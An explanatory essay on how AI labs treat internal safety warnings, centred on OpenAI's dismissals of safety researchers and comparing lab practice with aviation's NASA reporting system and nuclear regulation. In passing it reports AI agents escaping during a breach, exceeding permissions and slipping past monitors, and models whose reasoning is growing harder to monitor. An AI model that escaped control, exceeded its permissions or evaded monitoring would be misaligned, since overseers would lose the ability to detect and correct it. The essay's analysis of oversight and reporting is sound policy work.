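In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. The company accused both of leaking confidential information, according to a report in The Information cited by The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was also an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had been involved in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the previous November, so office politics is another possible explanation.

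That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its key secrets, and had shared it with some board members after a serious security incident. He said that human resources then gave him a warning for going to the board, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. As for the leak, he said that he had shown three outside researchers a planning document on safety after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the time. OpenAI denied that raising concerns, with the board or anyone else, had led to his dismissal.

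A memo to the board is an internal report. If the warning from human resources exists in writing and mentions the memo, it would show that OpenAI disciplined him for making such a report, though it would not prove why the company later dismissed him.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team. According to The Wall Street Journal, she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, and told colleagues that OpenAI could not reliably keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation absolutely false, and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. This case is even harder to judge from outside than Aschenbrenner's, because the alleged offence is unrelated to the product and publishing the evidence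 could expose the colleague.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Wang was a program manager on its safety team. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

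The researchers replied on October 8 with a public letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The next day, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not describe the violations or connect the dismissals with METR, the outside evaluator it had asked to examine the breach.

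Each researcher described a different reason:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
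| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and senior executives knew of his work with other companies, he checked with his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Balesni's reason comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors. Korbak says OpenAI gave him his reason only verbally, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

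The three accounts are easier to test than OpenAI's general statement. Logs would show how many of the executive's emails Wang opened, and a support ticket would show when she asked for her access to be removed. Balesni's managers could confirm what he had told them. Korbak's case depends more on judgment because, by his account, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation.

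Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of The Information's September 1 story about OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to check. They said the story had damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. Another rumor was that someone had shared a memo for the board. The researchers said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI specifically suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

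Using disappearing messages is weak evidence that someone leaked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of leakers use the setting and 45% of innocent people in the same circle use it for privacy. Finding that someone uses it would then only double the odds that they leaked. The setting also deletes messages that could have cleared the three researchers or proved the case against them.

OpenAI had invited Redwood and METR to examine the breach, so talking to someone at Redwood was not suspicious in itself. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the two groups had access for six days. The question is therefore what the researchers told Greenblatt and when. Nolan also cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An outside evaluator might need such details to understand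 how an agent escaped, but a competitor or a spy would want them too. OpenAI had recent cause to worry about spying. According to Free Press Journal, the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

### Whether the three were whistleblowers

Casar's letter calls the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but neither side's account quite fits the word. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say they disclosed nothing confidential and were doing their jobs. Nobody has shown that they went outside the company about a specific danger because managers had ignored it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, wrote on X that California law protects disclosures to the government or within a company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. He thought there probably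 shouldn't be one, and withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right.

The dismissals could still have been retaliation even if the three weren't whistleblowers, because a company can punish people for their known opinions or for helping an evaluator too willingly. All three had spoken publicly about AI risk in the weeks before the dismissals. On September 10 Balesni put the chance that AI could kill everyone above 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Three weeks later he had lost his job, but Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked the posts to the dismissals. The timing alone proves little, because hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed a public statement about AI risk that summer and the company did not dismiss them for it.

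Koch and his co-authors consider the dismissals hypocritical. On September 12 Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Late that month OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days later. But a company can invite evaluators in and still control what they see without contradicting itself, just as a bank can welcome its auditors and dismiss a clerk who emails them customers' passwords. The criticism is much stronger if OpenAI never told its staff where the limits were. The researchers say OpenAI left the limits unclear, while OpenAI says its policies are clear.

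### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company fired a critic for speaking up or for breaking a rule. In both cases, the company cites misconduct and the critic denies it. The company may withhold details to protect a colleague's privacy or a secret design, but it would also withhold them if it had something to hide. Former employees who did break a rule also have a reason to call their dismissal retaliation.

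Motives can also be mixed. A manager may discover a real violation but punish it only because the employee has been a nuisance. The question then is whether the company would have dismissed an uncritical employee for the same thing, which nobody can observe directly. Safety researchers are especially exposed to this problem because their work involves outsiders, and talking to an evaluator every day gives them many more chances to break a rule about sharing information.

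Dated written rules would be the most useful evidence in the OpenAI dispute. If a policy from before the investigation forbade private chats with evaluators, and the researchers had read it, their appeal to the norms of the time would be much weaker. If OpenAI wrote the rule afterwards, its claim that the researchers broke clear policies would be much less credible. Both sides could also be partly right, for example if OpenAI had a clear rule about model designs but none about how to talk to METR.

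Casar's group asked OpenAI whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. It would be at least as useful to know which employees had shared similar information and kept their jobs. Even that comparison can mislead if OpenAI looked for violations mainly among its critics.

Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, and 20 of them have criticized it publicly. Half of the critics and half of the other researchers have broken the same rule. The lab checks the phones of all 20 critics and 10 of the others, and dismisses everyone it catches.

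| Invented numbers | Critics | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 | 80 |
| Broke the rule | 10 | 40 |
| Phones checked | 20 | 10 |
| Caught and dismissed | 10 | 5 |
| **Share of rule-breakers dismissed** | **100%** | **12.5%** |

Every dismissed researcher in this example broke the rule, and the lab punished everyone it caught in the same way. Yet critics who broke the rule were eight times as likely to lose their jobs as others who broke it. So a fair comparison has to start with why the lab investigated these people.

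An independent review could examine all this without publishing secrets. OpenAI says it conducted a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), but a company's own investigation can't settle whether it acted fairly. The reviewer should be someone neither side could dismiss as biased, and would need to see the chats, the policies and comparable cases, then publish a conclusion. At Oxfam, outsiders had only a summary of an unpublished review, so they couldn't judge the complaints against the chief executive.

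Lawmakers asked OpenAI for some of this evidence, giving it until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The answers would give only OpenAI's side, but they would be specific enough for the researchers to contradict.

### How a justified dismissal can silence others

Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The three researchers have an obvious reason to believe this, and no survey shows how many of their former colleagues agree. A dismissal can discourage staff from doing either, even if they think it was probably deserved.

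Consider an engineer who wants to ask an approved evaluator about a strange test result. Before the dismissals the engineer put the chance of losing a job over such a conversation at 0.1%. Afterwards the engineer thinks it 80% likely that the three had really leaked secrets, in which case the old estimate still holds. But there is a 20% chance that OpenAI dismissed them for ordinary consultation, and in that case the engineer puts the risk at 5%:

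0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%

Although the engineer mostly believes the company, the risk they perceive is now about 11 times what it was. If an engineer already doubts that the conversation will achieve anything, that increase may be enough to stop them from having it.

A lab has good reason to deter leaks, and a vague explanation may deter them very effectively. But it also deters a lot of useful conduct, because people avoid anything that might resemble the offence. A lab can limit the damage without discussing anyone's personal record if it publishes the rule it enforced and examples of conversations it permits, much as the three researchers asked OpenAI to do. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access to the company.

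Surveillance can add to the uncertainty. AIWI reports that OpenAI built a tool that used internal Slack messages and emails to identify which employees had access to leaked information. Such a tool might clear innocent people quickly, but it might also worry anyone who had opened a document for a good reason shortly before it leaked.

### People who resigned

Employees who have decided to leave have less to fear from their employer, and their criticism is often broader. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. He had therefore objected internally before he left. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded in a public note that it is hard to make a new technology safe for the first time, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety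 reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). That is true, but it doesn't answer Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to products. A disagreement about priorities is harder to settle than a report of a skipped test, since reasonable people can differ on how much safety work is enough.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026. Wang, still at OpenAI, responded that it was "hard to overstate" the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. Coxon's departure would be evidence that Anthropic suppressed an internal report only if managers had heard the concern first and dismissed it, since someone can also resign because managers listened carefully but disagreed.

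David Robinson, a safety worker who was leaving OpenAI after three and a half years, published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, two days after news of the dismissals. He called the company's culture "broken", according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Robinson argued that AI labs repeatedly fail to control their systems and should meet standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. It had paused training on its most advanced models until it added safeguards.

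The pause partly supports both of them. OpenAI was willing to stop, but it would not have needed to if its existing safeguards had been good enough. Robinson's main argument is about industry-wide standards, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI treated any particular warning. Because he was already leaving, his essay also cannot show that employees who stayed felt free to write one.

### AIWI's tally

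AIWI, the whistleblower charity that Koch founded, had published six named cases by March 2026. Each entry below follows AIWI's own description:

| Case | Company | Raised internally first? | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | No | Influenced a California AI law |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Yes | Changes to an AI image generator |
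| Frances Haugen | Meta | No | Influenced European and British laws |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Yes | Recall of 2 million vehicles; won two legal cases |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Yes | Changes to internal policy and structure |
| Jack Poulson | Google | Yes | Google ended the product |

Four of the six reported concerns inside the company first and went outside later, the same order as in Beri and Baker's broader sample of whistleblowers. Outcomes for the people varied, and AIWI notes that many later founded nonprofits or kept working in the field. Jones still works at Microsoft.

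The tally is a poor guide to how often labs suppress reports. AIWI found more than 70 cases and chose those most relevant to AI safety or the leading AI companies, with more still to publish. Only two of the six named cases began in 2024 or later, and the last update came before the October dismissals. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review their entries but did not ask any of the companies for comment. Its finding that every case affected the company was almost guaranteed, because it counts public scrutiny as an impact, and a case has to attract some scrutiny before anyone can find it in news articles and public records.

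### Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

Of AIWI's 16 anonymous safety cases, six involve OpenAI and five involve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the most relevant xAI case, the company's safety team reportedly raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material and saw no action. The team had two or three people for most of 2025, so xAI may have lacked the staff to act as well as the will. AIWI also found that xAI sent no reports of such material in 2024 to the American center that collects them. AIWI did not ask xAI for its side, so the claim that nobody acted remains unconfirmed.

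A leaked internal policy showed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, with its chief ethicist's approval. Meta told Reuters in August 2025 that the passages were mistakes and that it had removed them. Formal approval makes it harder to report a problem internally, because an employee who objected would have been questioning a decision that the company's own ethics staff had already made. The leaked policy doesn't show whether anyone objected.

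AIWI's only case at Google DeepMind is the Right to Warn letter. That may be because DeepMind handles warnings better than its competitors, or because its staff are more reluctant to go public. Edmondson's hospital study showed how easily a low count can mislead. OpenAI's count could also mislead, because the company attracts more press attention than most and its staff were unusually willing to argue in public.

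### Warnings that labs heeded

In autumn 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's safety standards. The company evidently put a safety judgment ahead of a launch date, which it had not done when the two employees warned about monitoring. But Jain was a senior employee responsible for that judgment, and the delay followed several public incidents. The company would face a harder test if a junior engineer reported an unwelcome result when there had been no recent public incidents.

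The dispute over monitoring models' reasoning had a less satisfactory result. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can read it for signs of misbehavior. Korbak had studied why this monitoring was becoming less reliable in OpenAI's Astra models. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, publicly agreed that the method was fragile and getting worse, and said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Two days after one such statement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own technical paper describes as harder to monitor, according to Koch. The company may have thought other safeguards made up for the loss. Even so, Pachocki's public agreement with safety researchers did not stop the release of a model with the weakness they feared.

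Other warnings that labs heeded probably never became public, because a manager who fixes a fault after an engineer's email has little reason to announce it. Labs could publish a yearly count of the safety reports that changed a test, a model or a release date, without the details. Outside evaluators could then check a random sample of reports, including some the lab rejected, against the original emails.

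## Independent safety reporting in aviation and nuclear power

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the United States can report a danger to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Workers at American nuclear plants can report concerns to a regulator that can penalize their employer for retaliating. Both industries built these channels because even effective reporting within companies was not enough.

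### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died (Hooey, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 2021).

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots reported it to United's new internal reporting program, and the company warned all its pilots, according to *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 on NASA's reporting system. The process worked within United, but there was no system for passing such a warning to other airlines.

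The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in spring 1975 by inviting people to send reports to the FAA itself. Under the terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would discipline nobody for it, unless it involved an accident, a crime, recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct. However, pilots had to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, and the FAA promised anonymity only on request and only as far as the law allowed.

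Pilots and others in aviation were wary of this, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. William Reynard, who later directed it, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the aviation community had not specifically asked for a waiver of discipline. That suggests the FAA's role worried people more than the size of the waiver did. The FAA still pays for the system, so its independence depends on NASA holding the reports.

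### How NASA handles a report

An airline captain who nearly turns onto a closed taxiway because the painted marking is hard to see in the rain can report it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) online or by post. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA must forward it to the authorities with the captain's name attached. Otherwise NASA keeps the name only briefly and does not share it.

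An analyst may call the captain to ask, for example, how the taxiway was lit. The call has to come before NASA detaches the strip with the captain's name and contact details, which it returns as proof of filing without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete the airline's name and other identifying details. They combine reports of the same event, label its likely causes and add the more informative cases to a public database before NASA destroys the original reports.

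If a reported hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert to an organization that can fix it. In 2023, after an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction.

NASA cannot order anyone to make these changes. Its analysts are not allowed to check a report with other witnesses, so their alerts contain unproven claims for the recipients to investigate. This suits early warnings because the captain can report a problem without proof, and the airport can check the claim by inspecting the paint.

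### What the immunity covers

The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. But it may learn of the same violation in another way, such as from a controller. In that case it will still waive any fine or license suspension if the person who reported meets four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

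- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty. The original waiver was broader, and the FAA tightened it in 1979. Reynard thinks the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program. He also thinks a reporting system could succeed without a waiver, but only if the reports can't be used as evidence.

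The FAA's waiver would not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot whose mistake it learned about, so pilots' main protection from their employers is NASA's confidentiality. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached that confidentiality.

People also file reports for reasons other than immunity. About 42% of reports had nothing to do with infractions, according to a 2018 article from AOPA, a pilots' association.

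### Whether the reports make flying safer

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 11,992 reports in June 2026 and issued 35 alerts, or about one for every 340 reports, according to *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (NASA, 2026). Since 1976, it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. The workload grew, but Linda Connell, then the system's director, said that funding had been flat since 1997. InvestigateWest reported that analysts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them.

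*NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) counted 1,464 reports and 130 alerts in the system's first quarter. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the alerts and were taking action on 70, a little over half of the 130. The figures do not show how many hazards were real or how many the recipients removed.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) also credits the system with larger changes, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. The system probably helped, but others also worked on these changes, and NASA is describing its own success. NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

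There is also evidence that alerts and reports can fail. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997) describes an evaluation by the FAA and NASA that found a need to improve the alert process. In August 2026, NASA published a report from a controller who had seen a small plane cross the path of a jet approaching Teterboro Airport, near New York. The controller begged someone to review the approach and wrote that "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." NASA did not verify the claim. If it is true, the confidential system has let controllers report the hazard safely but has not led anyone to fix it.

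### Why the number of reports cannot show how common a hazard is

NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) warns that these may cover more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near collisions may also seem more common in one region only because more pilots there know about the reporting system. Total reports have grown about thirtyfold from around 400 a month in the early days, but this doesn't mean flying has become 30 times as dangerous.

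A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Reports to a business aviation safety group's program fell in 2025, and the group acknowledged that lower participation might be the reason. AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025) describes this as the more likely explanation, because reports to NASA had stayed high.

NASA says its count of reported events can safely serve as a minimum for how many occurred. Even that assumes the reports are accurate, which its analysts do not check. The reports are more useful for explaining how something went wrong than for measuring how often it happens. For example, one good description of a confusing taxiway is enough to justify sending someone to look at it.

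### Reporting rules in nuclear power

Nuclear power relies more on regulating how employers respond to reports than on secrecy. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.7, prohibits nuclear companies from punishing workers for raising safety concerns with managers or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can fine companies that violate the rule, and workers fired for raising concerns can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor.

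Nuclear plant workers usually raise safety concerns first with a supervisor or in the plant's log of faults. If they don't trust that route, they can use an employee concerns program. This office is outside the normal management chain, investigates concerns, and protects the names of those who raise them. An executive at the company that now owns Connecticut's Millstone plant said in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) that every nuclear plant has such a program.

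Workers can also go straight to the NRC, which has inspectors stationed at every operating plant. The NRC calls these reports allegations, and a panel of its staff decides whether to inspect, open an investigation or, without naming the worker, ask the company to look into the matter. The NRC then writes to the worker with the result.

An NRC employee who disagrees with one of the agency's technical decisions can also file a differing professional opinion, a written objection that the agency must formally answer. A small panel reviews the objection, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of its seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

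In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014. But he received a reasoned written reply, which the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch never got.

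### How Millstone's owner treated warnings

The three-reactor Millstone plant had a concerns program, and the federal rule protected its workers. Yet from the late 1980s, workers took a large number of complaints about safety and retaliation to the NRC. According to *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), the NRC confirmed many of them and cited the company for violations, but the company still handled many concerns badly.

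The owner, Northeast Utilities, knew about the problem by 1991, when an internal group blamed it on a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. Reviews in 1995 and January 1996 found many of the same faults, including managers who tended to punish employees for raising safety concerns. The company had not effectively carried out the earlier recommendations.

An NRC investigation file, with the employee's name removed, shows how one employee came to report his concerns about spent fuel outside the company. He told a manager in writing that he was not satisfied with the answers to his concerns and might go to the NRC. Later he wrote that a company task force was not addressing them either, and he then took them to the concerns program and the NRC.

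In autumn 1995 the NRC found possible violations in how Millstone refueled its Unit 1 reactor and cooled the spent fuel. The plant's practice did not match its own safety documents. Unit 1 closed for refueling that November, and equipment problems had shut the other two reactors by the end of March 1996. In June the NRC ruled that none of the three could restart without its commissioners' approval.

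An NRC review team found that Millstone workers had made an average of 42 allegations a year to the agency. The team took this as a sign that the company's program was not resolving concerns. A high number could also mean that workers trusted the NRC, but the company's own reviews supported the team's reading. The NRC (1996) mainly blamed the work environment and management failures.

### What the NRC ordered

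On October 24, 1996, the NRC barred Millstone from restarting any reactor until the company had a plan for handling concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The NRC also required the company to hire an independent overseer. The *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) excluded anyone from the overseer's team who had worked on the activities being checked. The team had free access to the site and had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every three months, so the company could not soften a finding before the NRC saw it.

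Workers could also confide a concern to the overseer, who had to encourage them to report it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. If they refused to do either, the overseer had to report it to the NRC.

The company chose Little Harbor Consultants. The firm measured the plant against 12 features of an ideal safety culture, using structured interviews, held in summer 1997 and February 1998, and observation of daily work. It also audited the concerns program and judged whether the company had met four criteria for restarting.

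Northeast Utilities expanded the concerns program from three or four full-time staff to about 25, who received about 14 concerns a month in 1997. That summer managers took action against two contractors who worked on valves, then decided the action was inappropriate and reversed it. In response to this and other disputes, the company set up a board to review serious discipline before it took effect. The board mainly checked whether the discipline might be retaliation or might frighten other staff.

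Other measures improved too. Employees' average rating of their managers rose from 4.71 to 5.80 on a scale from 1 to 8 between November 1996 and November 1997. The number of trouble spots on the company's list fell from 33 to nine, but the company had stopped listing those it caught early, so the NRC warned that this count might no longer be useful. NRC staff read 18 of the program's case files and judged that the investigations were unbiased. In two of those cases, they confirmed that the company had made the promised correction. The NRC staff therefore had better evidence that the company was handling concerns fairly than that it was fixing the underlying faults.

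On June 15, 1998, the commissioners authorized Unit 3 to restart, and it did so in July, more than two years after it shut down. Unit 2 followed in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again. In January 1999, NRC staff recommended ending the outside oversight, partly because allegations from Millstone had fallen substantially. One commissioner agreed in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* (1999) that the improvement had lasted seven months with little involvement from the consultants.

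Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the oversight ended, so that it would have no reason to flatter a future client. But Northeast Utilities wanted to keep using the firm, and NRC staff did not object, as Travers explains in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999). The staff thought Little Harbor had been suitably critical, and many local people trusted it. The exception was reasonable in this case, but if regulators often made it, later overseers could expect more work from the companies they were judging.

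### Why the rules did not prevent Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large hole in the lid of the reactor. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure.

The rule against retaliation applied at Davis-Besse, and NRC inspectors worked on site. Staff had seen signs of trouble for years. In 1990 engineers proposed cutting larger openings so workers could inspect and clean the lid, but managers repeatedly put off the job. In 2000 staff photographed rust-colored deposits flowing from the lid and included the photo in a report on the plant's condition, but nobody with the power to act treated the warning as urgent.

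In autumn 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at a similar plant, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant by December 31 for an inspection. The company objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision, but the commission's chairman disputed that conclusion. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

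A rule against retaliation protects employees who speak up, but it doesn't ensure that anyone understands what they report. People at Davis-Besse had grown used to the deposits, much as people at NASA had grown used to burnt O-rings. The regulator could demand an inspection but relied partly on the company's account of the lid, which was false.

### What AI labs could copy

The embedded assessors that some labs have agreed to admit are the closest equivalent to Little Harbor. Their reports would be more credible if the assessors worked under similar terms, with free access, a duty to report to the lab and an outside authority at the same time, and a ban on later work for the lab. Such assessors would be harder to find than in nuclear power, because many AI safety experts have worked for one of the few leading labs or hope to.

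An assessor inside one lab also does not solve the problem behind the TWA crash, because the lab could discover that its monitoring fails in certain conditions, fix the flaw and leave its competitors to make the same mistake. *ASRS* warns that companies may suppress safety information if it makes them look bad or puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A neutral body could share the lesson without revealing the lab's secrets, just as NASA can describe a misleading chart without naming the pilot. For example, an alert could explain that a monitor lost track of AI agents when they started new programs, and leave out how the lab built the monitor or the agents.

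Removing the reporter's name would protect lab staff much less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots stray from their altitude each year, but so few people see any one lab test result that a report could reveal who wrote it. A neutral body could make reporters harder to identify by waiting to combine reports from several labs before publishing, but it could not wait if the danger was urgent. AI staff therefore need protection against retaliation like that in the nuclear industry, as well as confidentiality.

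The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it is the agency that would punish them. At an AI lab the main threat comes from the employer, so protection has to come from a law or from a commitment that binds the employer. Present law protects some disclosures by lab staff, but its limits are uncertain. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI asked the company to set out its rules on outside contact, and the FAA's short list of conditions would be a good model for those rules. A board like Millstone's could also have reviewed the dismissals before they took effect, although it would need outside members to convince anyone who distrusted the company.

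Feedback is the easiest part of these systems for an AI lab to copy. NASA sends people who file reports a receipt, a letter of thanks and its latest safety newsletter, because they would stop reporting if they saw no value in doing so. A lab can privately tell an employee who files a report what it found and what it changed, without revealing anything to a competitor.

The NRC's power over Millstone is the hardest part to reproduce for AI labs. Millstone's owner could not restart its reactors until the commissioners were satisfied, which gave it a strong reason to improve. Governments have some power to restrict AI models, but no agency licenses labs the way the NRC licenses reactors, where permission to operate can depend on how managers treat staff who raise concerns. The NRC could also check Millstone's practice against detailed safety documents. AI has fewer agreed technical standards,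 but a regulator could start by holding each lab to its own written safety commitments.

Aviation's reporting system draws mostly on small errors that harmed nobody. AI labs have small failures too, such as when an agent exceeds its permissions or a monitor misses a warning sign. Labs could learn from these, while the worst AI accidents may be too rare to learn from in time. They could start by sharing reports of routine failures that several labs have probably had, since an engineer reveals less by describing one of these than by describing a new kind of failure.

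## Hotlines, speak-up guardians, dissent channels and rewards

Most employees have no equivalent of NASA or the nuclear regulator to report to. They may have a company hotline, a colleague whose job is to hear concerns, or a formal way to object to a policy. In some fields a regulator will pay them for information. Staff keep quiet mainly because they fear punishment or expect nothing to change. These four arrangements differ in which of those reasons they address.

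### Company hotlines

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American public companies have had to give staff a way to report accounting problems. Many pay an outside firm to take these reports. Employees phone or fill in a web form, anonymously if they choose, and the firm passes their reports to the company, whose own staff decide what to do about them.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million of these reports, made to more than 1,000 listed companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, the largest hotline provider, which withheld names and any free text written by the reporters. Personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1%, and accounting, the subject the law was written for, only 0.7%.

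Stubben and Welch wanted to know whether a busy hotline is a bad sign. If reports mostly reflect how many problems a company has, companies with more reports should later face more lawsuits. If reports help managers deal with problems early, they should face fewer. The second prediction held: more reports went with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives the size of the link in an earlier draft, which covered just over 900 companies:

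| Change that went with one standard deviation more hotline use | Next year | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

One standard deviation is a large increase in hotline use, roughly from the middle of the range to the top sixth if use follows a bell curve. The difference in lawsuits is small for an increase of that size, but the three-year difference in settlements is not.

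Hotline use may not be the cause of the fewer lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used theirs less. A well-run company might answer its hotline and also stay out of court for unrelated reasons. Researchers can adjust for age and profit, but they can hardly adjust for how decently a chief executive treats people. But the most obvious bias should weaken the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits, because a company with more problems should have more of both.

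Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm. A manager who hears early about a dangerous machine can avoid a lawsuit by repairing it or by settling quietly with the person it injured. A company with many sites could better test whether promoting its hotline reduces harm by doing so at a randomly chosen half of them and comparing injuries between the two groups.

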